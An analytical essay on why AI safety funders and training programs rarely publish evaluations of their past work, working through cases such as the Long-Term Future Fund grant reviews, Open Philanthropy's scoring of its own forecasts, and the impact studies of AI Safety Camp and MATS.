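# Why AI Safety Institutions Rarely Evaluate Their Own Past Work

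## What counts as evaluating past work

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Four kinds of institution do much of the organised work. Grantmakers, mostly philanthropic foundations and donor funds, pay other people to do research, teaching and advocacy. Training programs run courses and fellowships that prepare people for jobs in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a forum post by an evaluation specialist, covers 17 such programs. Government AI safety institutes test advanced models, publish research and advise officials. Safety teams at the companies that build the models write and apply the rules on when a model may be released and with what safeguards.

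Evaluators use the word "intervention" for grants, fellowships, rounds of tests and release rules alike. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British departments, defines an intervention as anything "intended to elicit change". After an intervention ends, someone can study whether it worked, either to do better next time or to account for the money. Few AI safety institutions have published such a study.

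In this field, "evaluation" also means a test of what an AI system can or will do. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI evaluations and standards* (2023) divides these tests into capability evaluations, which measure how powerful a model is, and alignment or safety evaluations, which test for dangerous behavior. The results help a company decide whether to release the model.

Evaluating an institution's work is different from evaluating AI models, though the two are easily confused. A round of model tests is itself an intervention whose effects can be evaluated, and an institute could run hundreds of rounds without ever checking those effects. Suppose a government institute tests a model before release, finds that it will help plan a cyberattack, and tells the developer. That is a model evaluation. To evaluate the institute's work, someone would have to find out whether the developer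 then fixed the flaw, and whether the developer's own testers would have caught it anyway.

### Ex-post evaluation and its neighbours

Much of the vocabulary comes from foreign aid. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the Islamic Development Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an ex-post evaluation as the evaluation of an intervention after it is completed. The evaluation may take place immediately or some time later, and it aims to find the reasons for success or failure and to draw conclusions for other work.

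That definition is loose. A study could satisfy it without asking what would have happened otherwise, and such a study can't show whether AI safety work has made anything safer. An ex-post evaluation, in the stricter sense needed here, is a study made after an intervention that compares what the intervention achieved with what people expected of it and with what would have happened without it. The UK government tells its departments to make both comparisons, and phrases the second as "What would have happened anyway?"

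("After" needs some care. A training program that runs twice a year is never finished, and a company policy may stay in force indefinitely. But each cohort finishes, and so does each version of a policy, and those are things a person can study.)

Several other activities look like ex-post evaluation but are not. The most common is monitoring, the continuing collection of data on how an intervention is going. In *Program Evaluation* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office, the audit and evaluation arm of Congress, distinguishes performance measurement, which is ongoing and tracks progress towards an agency's goals, from program evaluation, a discrete study of whether a program is working and why. A fellowship that records its applications, completion rates and satisfaction scores every term is monitoring itself. Those records would be useful in an evaluation, but satisfaction scores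 can stay high for years in a program that changes nothing.

A financial or compliance audit checks whether money was spent according to the rules. It can find every receipt in order even if a fellowship did nothing for its fellows' careers. The OECD/IsDB glossary also includes performance auditing, which does examine effectiveness, so readers have to look inside a report labeled "audit" to know which kind it is. An annual report usually combines monitoring figures with a narrative. It covers a period of time rather than a particular decision, and the institution chooses what to include.

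Advance estimates of cost-effectiveness are the work most easily mistaken for evaluation of past work, even by a careful reader. Before making a grant, a funder may calculate that it should bring people into the field at $100,000 each, with explicit assumptions and ranges of uncertainty. Evaluators call this appraisal, or ex-ante evaluation; the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* also uses the term "prospective evaluation". Such an estimate can be excellent, but it is a forecast and contains no information about what the grant did. It helps a later, ex-post evaluation because it records what the funder expected before anyone knew the result.

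### A fellowship, worked through

For example, suppose a fellowship costs $3 million and trains 100 people for careers in AI safety.

An evaluation of the fellowship begins with its theory of change, the steps by which it is supposed to reach its goal. The money pays for mentors and stipends. Mentoring gives the fellows skills and contacts, which get them safety jobs. In those jobs they do useful research, developers adopt it, and AI systems become less dangerous. Every step rests on an assumption, and the UK government suggests also writing out the "negative programme theory", the reasons why a step might fail. For example, the fellows might have got the jobs anyway. Employers might have a fixed number of posts, so that hiring a fellow means turning someone else away. The research might make models more capable without making them safer.

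An output is what the intervention produced: 100 people completed the fellowship. An outcome is what changed afterwards: 18 months later, 70 of the 100 hold safety jobs. Impact is how much of that change the fellowship caused. (Usage varies on this last word. In the OECD/IsDB glossary "impacts" are the ultimate or longer-term effects of an intervention, whereas an impact evaluation, for GAO, is one that estimates what would have happened without the program. The causal sense is the one that matters for whether something worked. A job 18 months later is hardly an ultimate effect, but if the fellowship caused it, it counts.)

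Estimating impact from an outcome requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose the program also follows up 100 similar applicants it rejected and finds that 55 of them hold safety jobs too. Then about 55 of the 100 fellows would presumably have got safety jobs without the fellowship, and the fellowship accounts for the other 15 who hold them.

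Those 15 people have safety jobs because of the fellowship, but the jobs might have existed without it. If other candidates would have filled two thirds of them equally well, the field has gained five people rather than 15.

| What the program counts | Calculation | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in safety jobs | 70 | 70 | about $43,000 |
| Additional placements | 70 − 55 | 15 | $200,000 |
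| People added to the field | 15 × ⅓ | 5 | $600,000 |

The same $3 million and 100 fellows give three prices, all of them correct, and the highest is 14 times the lowest. The $43,000 figure is the amount spent per fellow now in a safety job, which no funder should care much about. The fellowship may still have been worthwhile at $600,000, since a good researcher may be worth far more than that to the field. But a funder choosing between the fellowship and paying researchers' salaries would decide differently at $43,000 than at $600,000.

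How much to trust the 15 depends mostly on how similar the accepted and rejected applicants were. A program tries to admit its strongest applicants, so those it rejects were probably somewhat less likely to find safety jobs to begin with, and part of the gap reflects selection rather than teaching. The usual remedy is to compare applicants just above the acceptance cutoff with those just below it, an idea that regression discontinuity designs build on. If many of the rejected applicants did a rival fellowship, however, the comparison measures one fellowship against the other and understates the effect of training compared with no training at all.

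Chance also affects the result. With only 100 people in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval around the gap runs from about 2 to about 28 additional placements, which puts the cost of each one between roughly $107,000 and $1.5 million. A well-made comparison on a single cohort would therefore show that the fellowship probably had an effect, but the cost per additional placement would remain very uncertain. Pooling several cohorts would narrow the range.

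The two-thirds figure is even less reliable. Following up with applicants can't establish it, because it depends on what employers would have done. Someone would have to ask the employers, and they may not know. A count at 18 months also misses how much sooner the fellowship got people into jobs. If it got someone a job a year sooner than they would have found one alone, a count taken after that later date shows no effect, even though the field gained an extra year of their work.

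All of this covers the theory of change only up to the jobs. The later steps, from research to adoption to safer systems, remain assumptions.

### Four tests

Four questions separate an ex-post evaluation in the strict sense from the things that resemble it.

1. Does it concern a named past action, such as one grant, one cohort or one version of a policy?
2. Does it compare the results with what the institution expected beforehand?
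3. Does it estimate the counterfactual?
4. Could it have come out badly in public?

The first is there because an evaluation needs a subject that can fail, such as the 2026 spring cohort rather than "our work on talent." The second matters because whether a result is good or bad depends on what was expected. If the funder of the invented fellowship had forecast 30 additional placements, 15 would be disappointing, and each would have cost twice as much as expected. If it had forecast five, 15 would be a great success. Without a written forecast, people tend to misremember their expectations as closer to what happened.

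A comparison group is the most familiar way to meet the third test, but not the only one. The UK government asks for rigorous comparison "either in time, between groups or to alternative theories", and the last option makes the test fair to company policies and government advice. A release rule at a single company, for example, has no pool of rejected applicants to compare against. An investigator can still check the rule's theory of change step by step against the records, asking whether the rule delayed a release, whether staff fixed anything during the delay, and whether the date would have slipped anyway because of something else, such as a supply problem or a rival's launch. This method, which evaluators call contribution analysis, gives a rougher answer than a comparison of 200 careers but still passes the test.

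The fourth test, whether outsiders would have learned of a bad result, isn't part of the standard definition of evaluation. An unpublished study may still be a good one, but outsiders need this test to judge whether an institution's work succeeds, because a published success means little if failures go unpublished. GAO lists transparency and independence among its principles of quality. The UK government says evaluators should document their design before they start, publish all their reports, and describe the uncertainty in their findings. Its rule of thumb is "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", which allows for legal limits and sensitive data. An institution can pass the fourth test while studying itself if it fixes the method and promises publication before it knows the result, though an outside evaluator makes the promise easier to believe.

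Not every project needs all four. A $5,000 travel grant doesn't need a comparison group. The UK government wants only light-touch checks on cheap, low-risk measures that already have good evidence behind them, and substantial studies where the cost, the uncertainty or the potential for learning is high. By that standard, most small AI safety grants need little evaluation, but large programs and major policies need substantial studies because they are expensive and there is little evidence on whether they work.

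### Three invented cases

A government institute's list of achievements might include testing 20 models, releasing 40 papers and briefing officials in a dozen countries. The list passes the first test, since these are specific past actions, but fails the other three. It includes no target set in advance and no guess at what developers or officials would have done without the institute. It also cannot show that the institute did badly, because whoever compiles it leaves out what went wrong.

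A company replaces a rule in its safety policy and explains why. The old rule required a review before every release. The company had expected each review to take two weeks, but reviews took seven, and teams began to skip them. The explanation passes the first two tests well because it names the rule and a specific expectation that proved wrong. It fails the third because nobody has estimated whether the rule made releases any safer. It barely passes the fourth because the company published an unflattering fact, but decided to publish after it knew the facts and chose which ones to share.

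A funder has its staff spend two months reviewing a fellowship before deciding whether to renew its large grant. They compare the fellows with near-miss applicants, check the result against the forecast in the original grant file, and write a frank report that the funder keeps internal. This review passes the first three tests but fails the fourth. It is still easily the best work of the three, and it may help the funder make a much better decision.

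Outsiders can't see this review, so they can't tell this funder from one whose staff did a careless review or none at all. We therefore need to distinguish three claims: that nobody did an evaluation, that somebody did one and didn't publish it, and that a search found none. Outsiders can rarely establish the first, because it concerns what happened inside an institution. The second needs someone who knows about the review to say that it exists. A search of public documents can by itself support only the third, and how strongly it does so depends on the quality of the search.

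## What grantmakers have published about their past grants

Of the four kinds of institution, grantmakers should find it easiest to evaluate their past work. A grant has a named recipient, a sum, a date and usually a few sentences on what the money is for, so a reviewer at least knows what to check. Even so, the public record on AI safety grants is thin. One outsider reviewed 23 grants by a small fund, and the field's best-known large funder scored several hundred of its own forecasts. Much of the rest covers only what funders gave and why.

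### A review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund was a small fund that took donations from 2017 until 2026 and made mostly small grants, many to individuals. It was one of four funds on EA Funds, a platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched for donors who want experts to choose where their money goes. It covered the long-term future in general, though in its last years most of the money went to work on AI risk.

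In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, by which time every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He worked alone and almost entirely from public information. For each grantee, he briefly searched Google and two web forums where much of the field's discussion takes place, then made a judgement. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest, which left 23 grants worth $803,650.

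| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which part of him found disappointing. The rate in his table is higher, since the top two rows hold 11 of the 23 grants (48%) and $325,750 (about 41% of the money). He doesn't show how he got 30 to 40%, but he may have included the five excluded grants in the totals, which would give 39% of the grants (11 of 28) and 33% of the money ($325,750 of $998,650). If so, his figure is too low, because it counts the excluded grants as failures even though he never judged them.

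The six grants with very little information make a much bigger difference because they account for more than a third of the money. They averaged about $48,000 each, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

| Treatment of the six grants | Success rate by grants | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| Count them as successes | 74% | 76% |

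Sempere at first leaned towards counting grants as failures if he could find no results from them. Then he followed up on some of the grants and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. So the true success rate is probably somewhat above 48%, but a web search can't show by how much.

Sempere counted a grant as successful if it achieved the fund's stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He was comparing results with the fund's expectations, but he had no access to the applications and had to reconstruct those expectations from a paragraph or two of published rationale.

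Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected", but said the real question was whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, and he couldn't tell. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, so the fund could claim only part of the credit.

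The other example was a $50,000 grant to a community hub in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the money kept the hub open until 2020, after which it covered its own costs. This counterfactual claim is fairly believable, but it comes from the person who received the grant.

The categories also don't show how large a grant's effect was. A grant can do as well as expected when little was expected, and a single enormous success could be worth more than the other 22 grants together without changing the table. This is a serious gap for a fund that was deliberately making risky bets.

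Judged by the standard set out earlier, the review covers specific past grants, loosely compares them with expectations, and publishes an unflattering total. It contains almost no estimate of what the grantees would have done without the money. Sempere kept the other grant-by-grant judgements private, largely to spare the grantees, so outsiders can't check them. He did share them with some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. The review is still the best public evidence on what the fund's grants achieved. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review.

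### What the fund said about itself

A year later, *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work* (2022), an anonymous critic's project-by-project review of CEA, reported that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants but "has never published any post-grant assessments". The critic had missed Sempere's review and learned of it only in 2024, from a comment thread. That review doesn't contradict the finding, since Sempere was not writing for the fund. But the critic missed it despite spending a long time looking for exactly this kind of document, so any claim that none exists should be tentative.

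The critic also described a review that somebody seems to have done but not published. CEA's separate EA Grants program distributed roughly $1.5 million. In November 2019 Nicole Ross, who ran it, wrote that she had developed a process for evaluating completed grants and promised to post a write-up she was working on. The write-up never appeared, and outsiders instead got a short summary describing a "mixed track record", with some grants exciting, some promising, some impossible to judge from the information she had, and some that raised concerns.

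Meanwhile the Long-Term Future Fund was growing quickly. Asya Bergal, its outgoing chair, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. In that year, its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. To save time, Bergal stopped requiring payout reports, in which managers explained their grants, and the fund switched to a database. She also stopped requiring grantees to accept public reporting. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money went to grants that the fund didn't disclose.

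Bergal openly described a trade-off between adding to public knowledge about grantmaking and making more good grants. She preferred the second, though she thought it was too bad that there had been so few reports. Her best guess was that the fund had been "pretty (positively) impactful", and she named seven grantees that stood out as great, including Miles and the research training program SERI MATS. Those may well have been excellent grants, but her list, like any list of achievements, leaves out the failures and what would have happened without the grants. For information on the fund's impact, she referred readers to the payout reports and the database, which mostly record decisions to give money and contain little about what happened next.

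The fund did collect information on results through progress reports that grantees sent every six months, and managers used these reports when grantees reapplied. One manager had argued that a new application was the right time to review the old grant carefully, because the review would then inform a real decision. That is a sensible reason to review renewals, but people whose projects failed are presumably less likely to reapply, so a funder that reviews only renewals will see a disproportionate share of its successes.

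The fund's staff said that lightweight internal checks suggested upskilling grants, which pay someone to study for a career in the field, were often useful. They also said they expected to publish a fuller evaluation, preferably done with outside groups to reduce bias.

The lack of published results became a subject of public argument in June 2024. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, pointed to a $100,000 grant that the fund had made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games, a company that was to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game outside the fund's own database. Nicolae added that there were numerous other cases, many of them worse, but did not list them.

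The manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said the fund probably wouldn't make it again. But the grant was made when money was abundant and good projects were scarce, and most early-stage ventures fail. Another fund employee believed that the developer had worked the promised hours. Neither side had a fair sample, because Nicolae had chosen a striking failure and the fund, which held progress reports on all its grantees, had published nothing that could show whether the failure was typical.

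Even if the game had been finished, its value would have been hard to judge. Commenters mentioned an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Another knew several people who had come across safety ideas through it, and guessed that this was worth more than $100,000. Both were judging from people they knew, and the second admitted that finding out would take a proper survey.

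In the same discussion, the fund's staff agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluation. They added that it had "commissioned some work in this space but were unhappy with the results", and that finding a better approach should probably be a priority for the next half year. So at least one evaluation got under way that outsiders have never seen. It's unclear from the reply whether the work was poor or the verdict was unwelcome, though the remark about a better approach suggests the work was poor.

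No such evaluation has surfaced since, and in August 2026 the fund announced that it was closing. Caleb Parikh, who had led it, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026): other funders had moved into the area, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best were legally awkward for CEA. He explained how the fund would spend its last $3.7 million or so, but did not review what the earlier grants had achieved. He did cite the fund's track record as a reason for retiring its name, saying that it mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team would have to earn its own track record.

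The new team runs the Transformative AI Fund. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), its head, Lowe Lundin, wrote that the old fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, and called it "highly impactful". Sempere's review covers less than 3% of those grants and a little over 2% of the money, all from 2018 and 2019. For the rest, that claim rests on the opinion of people close to the fund. Lundin promises better evidence for the new fund, in quarterly reports that include an impact assessment. The first is due before the end of 2026, and he asks readers to judge the fund by these reports. The early ones can't include much evidence about outcomes, since the grants will be only months old.

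### Reviewing the funder instead of the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund did pass one outside review. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, assesses the grantmakers it recommends and reviewed the fund in 2023. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room to use more money, and donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks had no clearly better option. Giving What We Can also thought the fund needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster.

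Those findings all concern how the fund chose grants, how it dealt with applicants or what it could do with more money, and none covers what a past grant changed. A donor who hears that a fund has been "evaluated" and is "top-rated" may well assume that the evaluators checked the results of its grants.

In a companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) assessed Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker in the same area. To consider the cost-effectiveness of its past grants, he read the reasoning behind six grants or grant investigations, in some cases with documents about the follow-up, and concluded that the grants were plausibly highly cost-effective. But he was asking whether any other option looked clearly better "ex-ante", so he gave a second opinion on Longview's forecasts without checking how they turned out.

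Townsend acknowledged that Giving What We Can had itself started the Longview fund a year earlier, that he could see only some of the grants, and that experts in the field often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm. He also said that about ten researcher-days were available for each organisation, and that planning and correspondence took up a good part of them. Ten days is too short to trace the effects of a portfolio of research grants.

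These reviews affected where money went. Giving What We Can runs its own fund for catastrophic risks, and from 2023 it split that fund's budget between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Longview fund. Both of those funds are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the organisation approached eight possible replacements about being evaluated. Only one was available and ready, and it works on nuclear weapons policy. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have some grants to review.

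### Scoring predictions about grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, directed over $1 billion that year across causes ranging from farm animal welfare to AI, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its most systematic published review of its past work is a study of how well its staff predict what will happen after a grant.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy records and scores predictions about its grants. The staff member investigating a possible grant writes an internal case for it, using a template with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction needs a probability, an event and a date, for example a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. If Open Philanthropy makes the grant, the predictions go into a database. When the grant comes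 up for renewal, or when the date has passed, the investigator marks each one true, false or not assessed. Investigators can then see on a personal dashboard whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due for scoring. They had scored 743 of these, marking 382 true and 361 false. They had looked at another 115 but could not settle them, and the remaining 487 were overdue.

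To measure accuracy, Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers "50%" to every question scores 0.25.

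Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, only a little better than a coin toss. Prieto compared this with 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in a forecasting tournament, but warned that the tournament's questions were very different.

The score is more informative when split into parts. One part depends on calibration, such as whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and the staff were generally well calibrated.

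| Stated confidence | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

The last row is the exception. When investigators were more than 90% sure, they were right five times out of eight. Prieto interprets this as overconfidence, and he is probably right, but eight predictions are very few. By his method for calculating uncertainty, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 83%.

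The other part is resolution, the ability to tell which events will happen and which won't. Someone who always says "50%" about events that happen half the time has perfect calibration and no resolution. When about half of all predictions come true, resolution can range from 0 to 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's was 0.037. Its investigators were roughly calibrated, but they were not very good at separating the milestones a grantee would reach from those it would miss. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought this was probably due to lack of effort, since most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to make.

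None of this measures impact. Suppose an investigator gives a 90% chance that a fellowship will fill its 100 places and a 70% chance that most of the fellows will hold safety jobs 18 months later, and both things happen. The Brier score is 0.05, which is excellent (lower is better). The score would be the same if all of those fellows would have got safety jobs without the fellowship. A funder that gives each of its projects a 5% chance of success, and then sees them all fail, gets an even better score of 0.0025. In an internal Open Philanthropy document that Prieto quotes, Muehlhauser wrote that staff might never know whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but could at least check whether their predictions came true.

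The scoring has weak points even as a test of forecasting. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were in touch with the grantee. Investigators chose their own questions and could pick easy ones, perhaps without meaning to. Some questions were about the funder's own opinion, such as whether it would want to renew the grant. The overdue predictions, more than a third of those due, are unlikely to be a random sample. Prieto lists most of these problems himself. He gives no separate score for AI safety grants, and he doesn't match predictions to outcomes for named grants, so readers can't tell which grants disappointed.

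Still, the forecasts would provide the written expectations needed to evaluate past grants. Another 1,448 predictions were not yet due in March 2022. Only 13% of all the predictions looked four years ahead or more, so most of the 1,448 should have come due by now. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has published a later tally.

### Reviews that stay inside

When Coefficient Giving considers renewing a grant, Prieto writes, the investigator collects information about how the original grant went. Large grantees tend to come back for renewals, so the funder presumably holds many such reviews, some of them perhaps quite thorough. The write-ups are internal, and there is no public information on how often they include a counterfactual estimate or have led the funder to cut a grantee off.

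When Coefficient Giving does publish reflections on its grantmaking, they can be candid about something other than what the grants achieved. In 2026 it wrote up its first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, in AI safety among other fields. It had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25%, and it received 474. It had planned to give away about $5 million and awarded just over $13 million to 28 organisations. The staff concluded from the failed forecast that they had systematically underestimated the size and quality of the field. That is a real lesson, but it concerns the applicants, and the grants had barely begun at the time of writing.

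According to the same piece, every dollar should produce about $5,500 of social benefit. The staff describe this appraisal as early and uncertain, and say they will aim to share more as they learn how the grants play out.

Many people would like to see a review of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, worth $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI went on to become one of the leading AI companies, so the stakes were unusually high, whether the grant made the company more careful or merely helped it advance. A proper review would have to establish what the board seat changed and whether OpenAI would have developed differently without the money. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy has published one, so a targeted search is needed before listing the grant as unevaluated.

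It is also not established whether two other funders, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have published reviews of their past grants. The Future of Life Institute made an early round of AI safety research grants in 2015, long enough ago that a reviewer could trace what became of the research and the people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. According to Parikh, this fund and a smaller one have distributed over $100 million through the procedure. Donors should be able to use the rankings to check which evaluators favoured projects that turned out well, and so which evaluators to trust in the next round.

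## What training programs know about their effects

Training programs have an advantage in evaluation over grantmakers, whose projects are mostly unlike one another. A program puts dozens of people through the same course, turns away many similar applicants, and can look up most people in both groups online a year or two later. Many programs follow up with their graduates. But in 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs, audited 17 of them and found none that had published what happened to the applicants it rejected.

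Thomas-Walters used AI to search the programs' public pages for claims about results, then checked every figure against the live page. The audit counted how many programs met each of five standards.

| What the program publishes | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
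| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

The first row matters most. Programs that mention a counterfactual estimate it by asking participants what they would have done otherwise. But according to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programs score their applicants, reject most of them, and keep their contact details, so each could compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly turned down.

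Thomas-Walters also thought that the programs with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has raised $35 million. It advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. Kairos, another training organisation, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Some of the most impressive figures appear only in advertising. LASR Labs gives its 90% placement rate in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gives its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

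These are only a handful of examples, and at least one large program doesn't fit. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, replied that MATS has the most money of the 17 and tries to share a lot of data. Thomas-Walters had already called it one of the most transparent. Kidd also suspected that AI Safety Camp commissioned its study because its fundraising was going badly.

An audit of public pages can't show that a program lacks better evidence in its files, let alone that the program doesn't work. Kidd said, for example, that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times and kept the investigations private. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, had written an impact assessment for a funding application but released it only after reading the audit.

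ML4Good says the assessment meets three of the five standards in full. It gives a response rate (with an attempt to extrapolate to non-respondents), a full cost per outcome, and caveats beside the headline figure. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni but not before teaching them, which is about half of what Thomas-Walters asked for. The assessment has no comparison group, though ML4Good aims to have one for its next cohort.

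### Counting new researchers at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp paid for an outside study, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). The camp puts people interested in the field into small teams, each with a mentor, to work on a research project for a few weeks. Sam Holton, who did the investigation, thought that so short a program was unlikely to make anyone much more productive in the long run, and that the quality of safety research was too hard to judge. He therefore concentrated on how many people became AI safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp.

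Holton began with a survey of participants from every camp, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. People with strong feelings about a program are the most likely to answer a survey about it, so Holton put more weight on a second method that didn't need replies. His team looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all virtual and had taken place long enough ago for careers to have developed.

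Of the 101, 21 had published nothing before the camp but afterwards published at least one work on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project and anything that grew out of it. Holton excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. He rounded this to 5–10% and estimated a 70% chance that future camps would fall in that range. He had expected to find almost nobody, but found several clear cases.

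The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton assumed 100 participants. If 5–10% of them became researchers, the program would produce five to ten new researchers a year, at a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 each.

| | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 new researchers | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 new researchers | $12,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the two middle values, "$12–30K per researcher". One assumes the small budget and the low success rate, and the other assumes the large budget and the high rate. That pairing would make sense if a better-funded camp converted more people, but Holton presents no evidence that it would. The $6,000 and $60,000 figures are just as consistent with his data.

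The cost per new researcher may be even higher than $60,000. With only eight successes among 101 people, the true conversion rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% because of sampling error alone. Arb Research also calculated a much more cautious rate from the survey by assuming that the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply. That rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%, which would put the cost of each new researcher between about $37,000 and $187,000. These estimates are also partly forecasts, because they combine proposed budgets for future camps with conversion rates from past ones.

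The main weakness, which Holton acknowledges, is that people who apply to AI Safety Camp are already interested in AI safety. Someone who publishes a first paper a year after the camp might have published it anyway, and the study doesn't compare participants with rejected applicants. The earliest camps would have had few rejected applicants. One alumnus recalled that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of those who applied. Other errors would make the study understate the camp's effect. Holton removed everyone with earlier research experience, which may have left out people whom the camp drew from ordinary AI research into safety, and a count of publications misses anyone who went into work that doesn't produce papers.

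The evaluators were also close to the camp. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni with friends in its community, and Yagudin co-wrote the assessment. Arb disclosed this and said that Holton had worked independently, though it invited both directors and the camp's organisers to comment on the draft. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and Holton presents him as a typical researcher produced by it. Holton gives the number of such respondents as four in one place and five in another, so Leech accounts for a quarter or a fifth of them. His survey answer does not affect the 7.9%, which comes from the career tracking.

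Even so, Holton showed how he got from 101 participants to eight and published the numbers that make the camp look expensive. None of the other 16 programs has released an outside study of this kind.

### Asking fellows what would have happened

MATS matches fellows with experienced researchers who mentor them. In a 2024 report on its first four programs, MATS reported results for 72 alumni, 46% of those eligible. Of the 72, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were in the field.

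With a 46% response rate, the true share of alumni working in the field could be far from the reported 78%. The figures imply about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 56 reported that they were working in the field. If none of the 85 or so who didn't reply were in the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni whose careers went well are probably more likely to reply, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

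The report's main counterfactual figure is also 78%, the share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This counts someone who thinks there was a one in five chance that the publication depended on MATS the same as someone who is nearly certain of it. "Publication" is also a broad term, and the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, a web forum. The answers about speed and quality are more modest: 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

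Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% of alumni would have come without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People that keen would probably have entered the field anyway, Thomas-Walters argued, in which case MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the effect of its training. This is a reasonable worry, but fellows would also be willing to come unpaid if the program were extremely useful to them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

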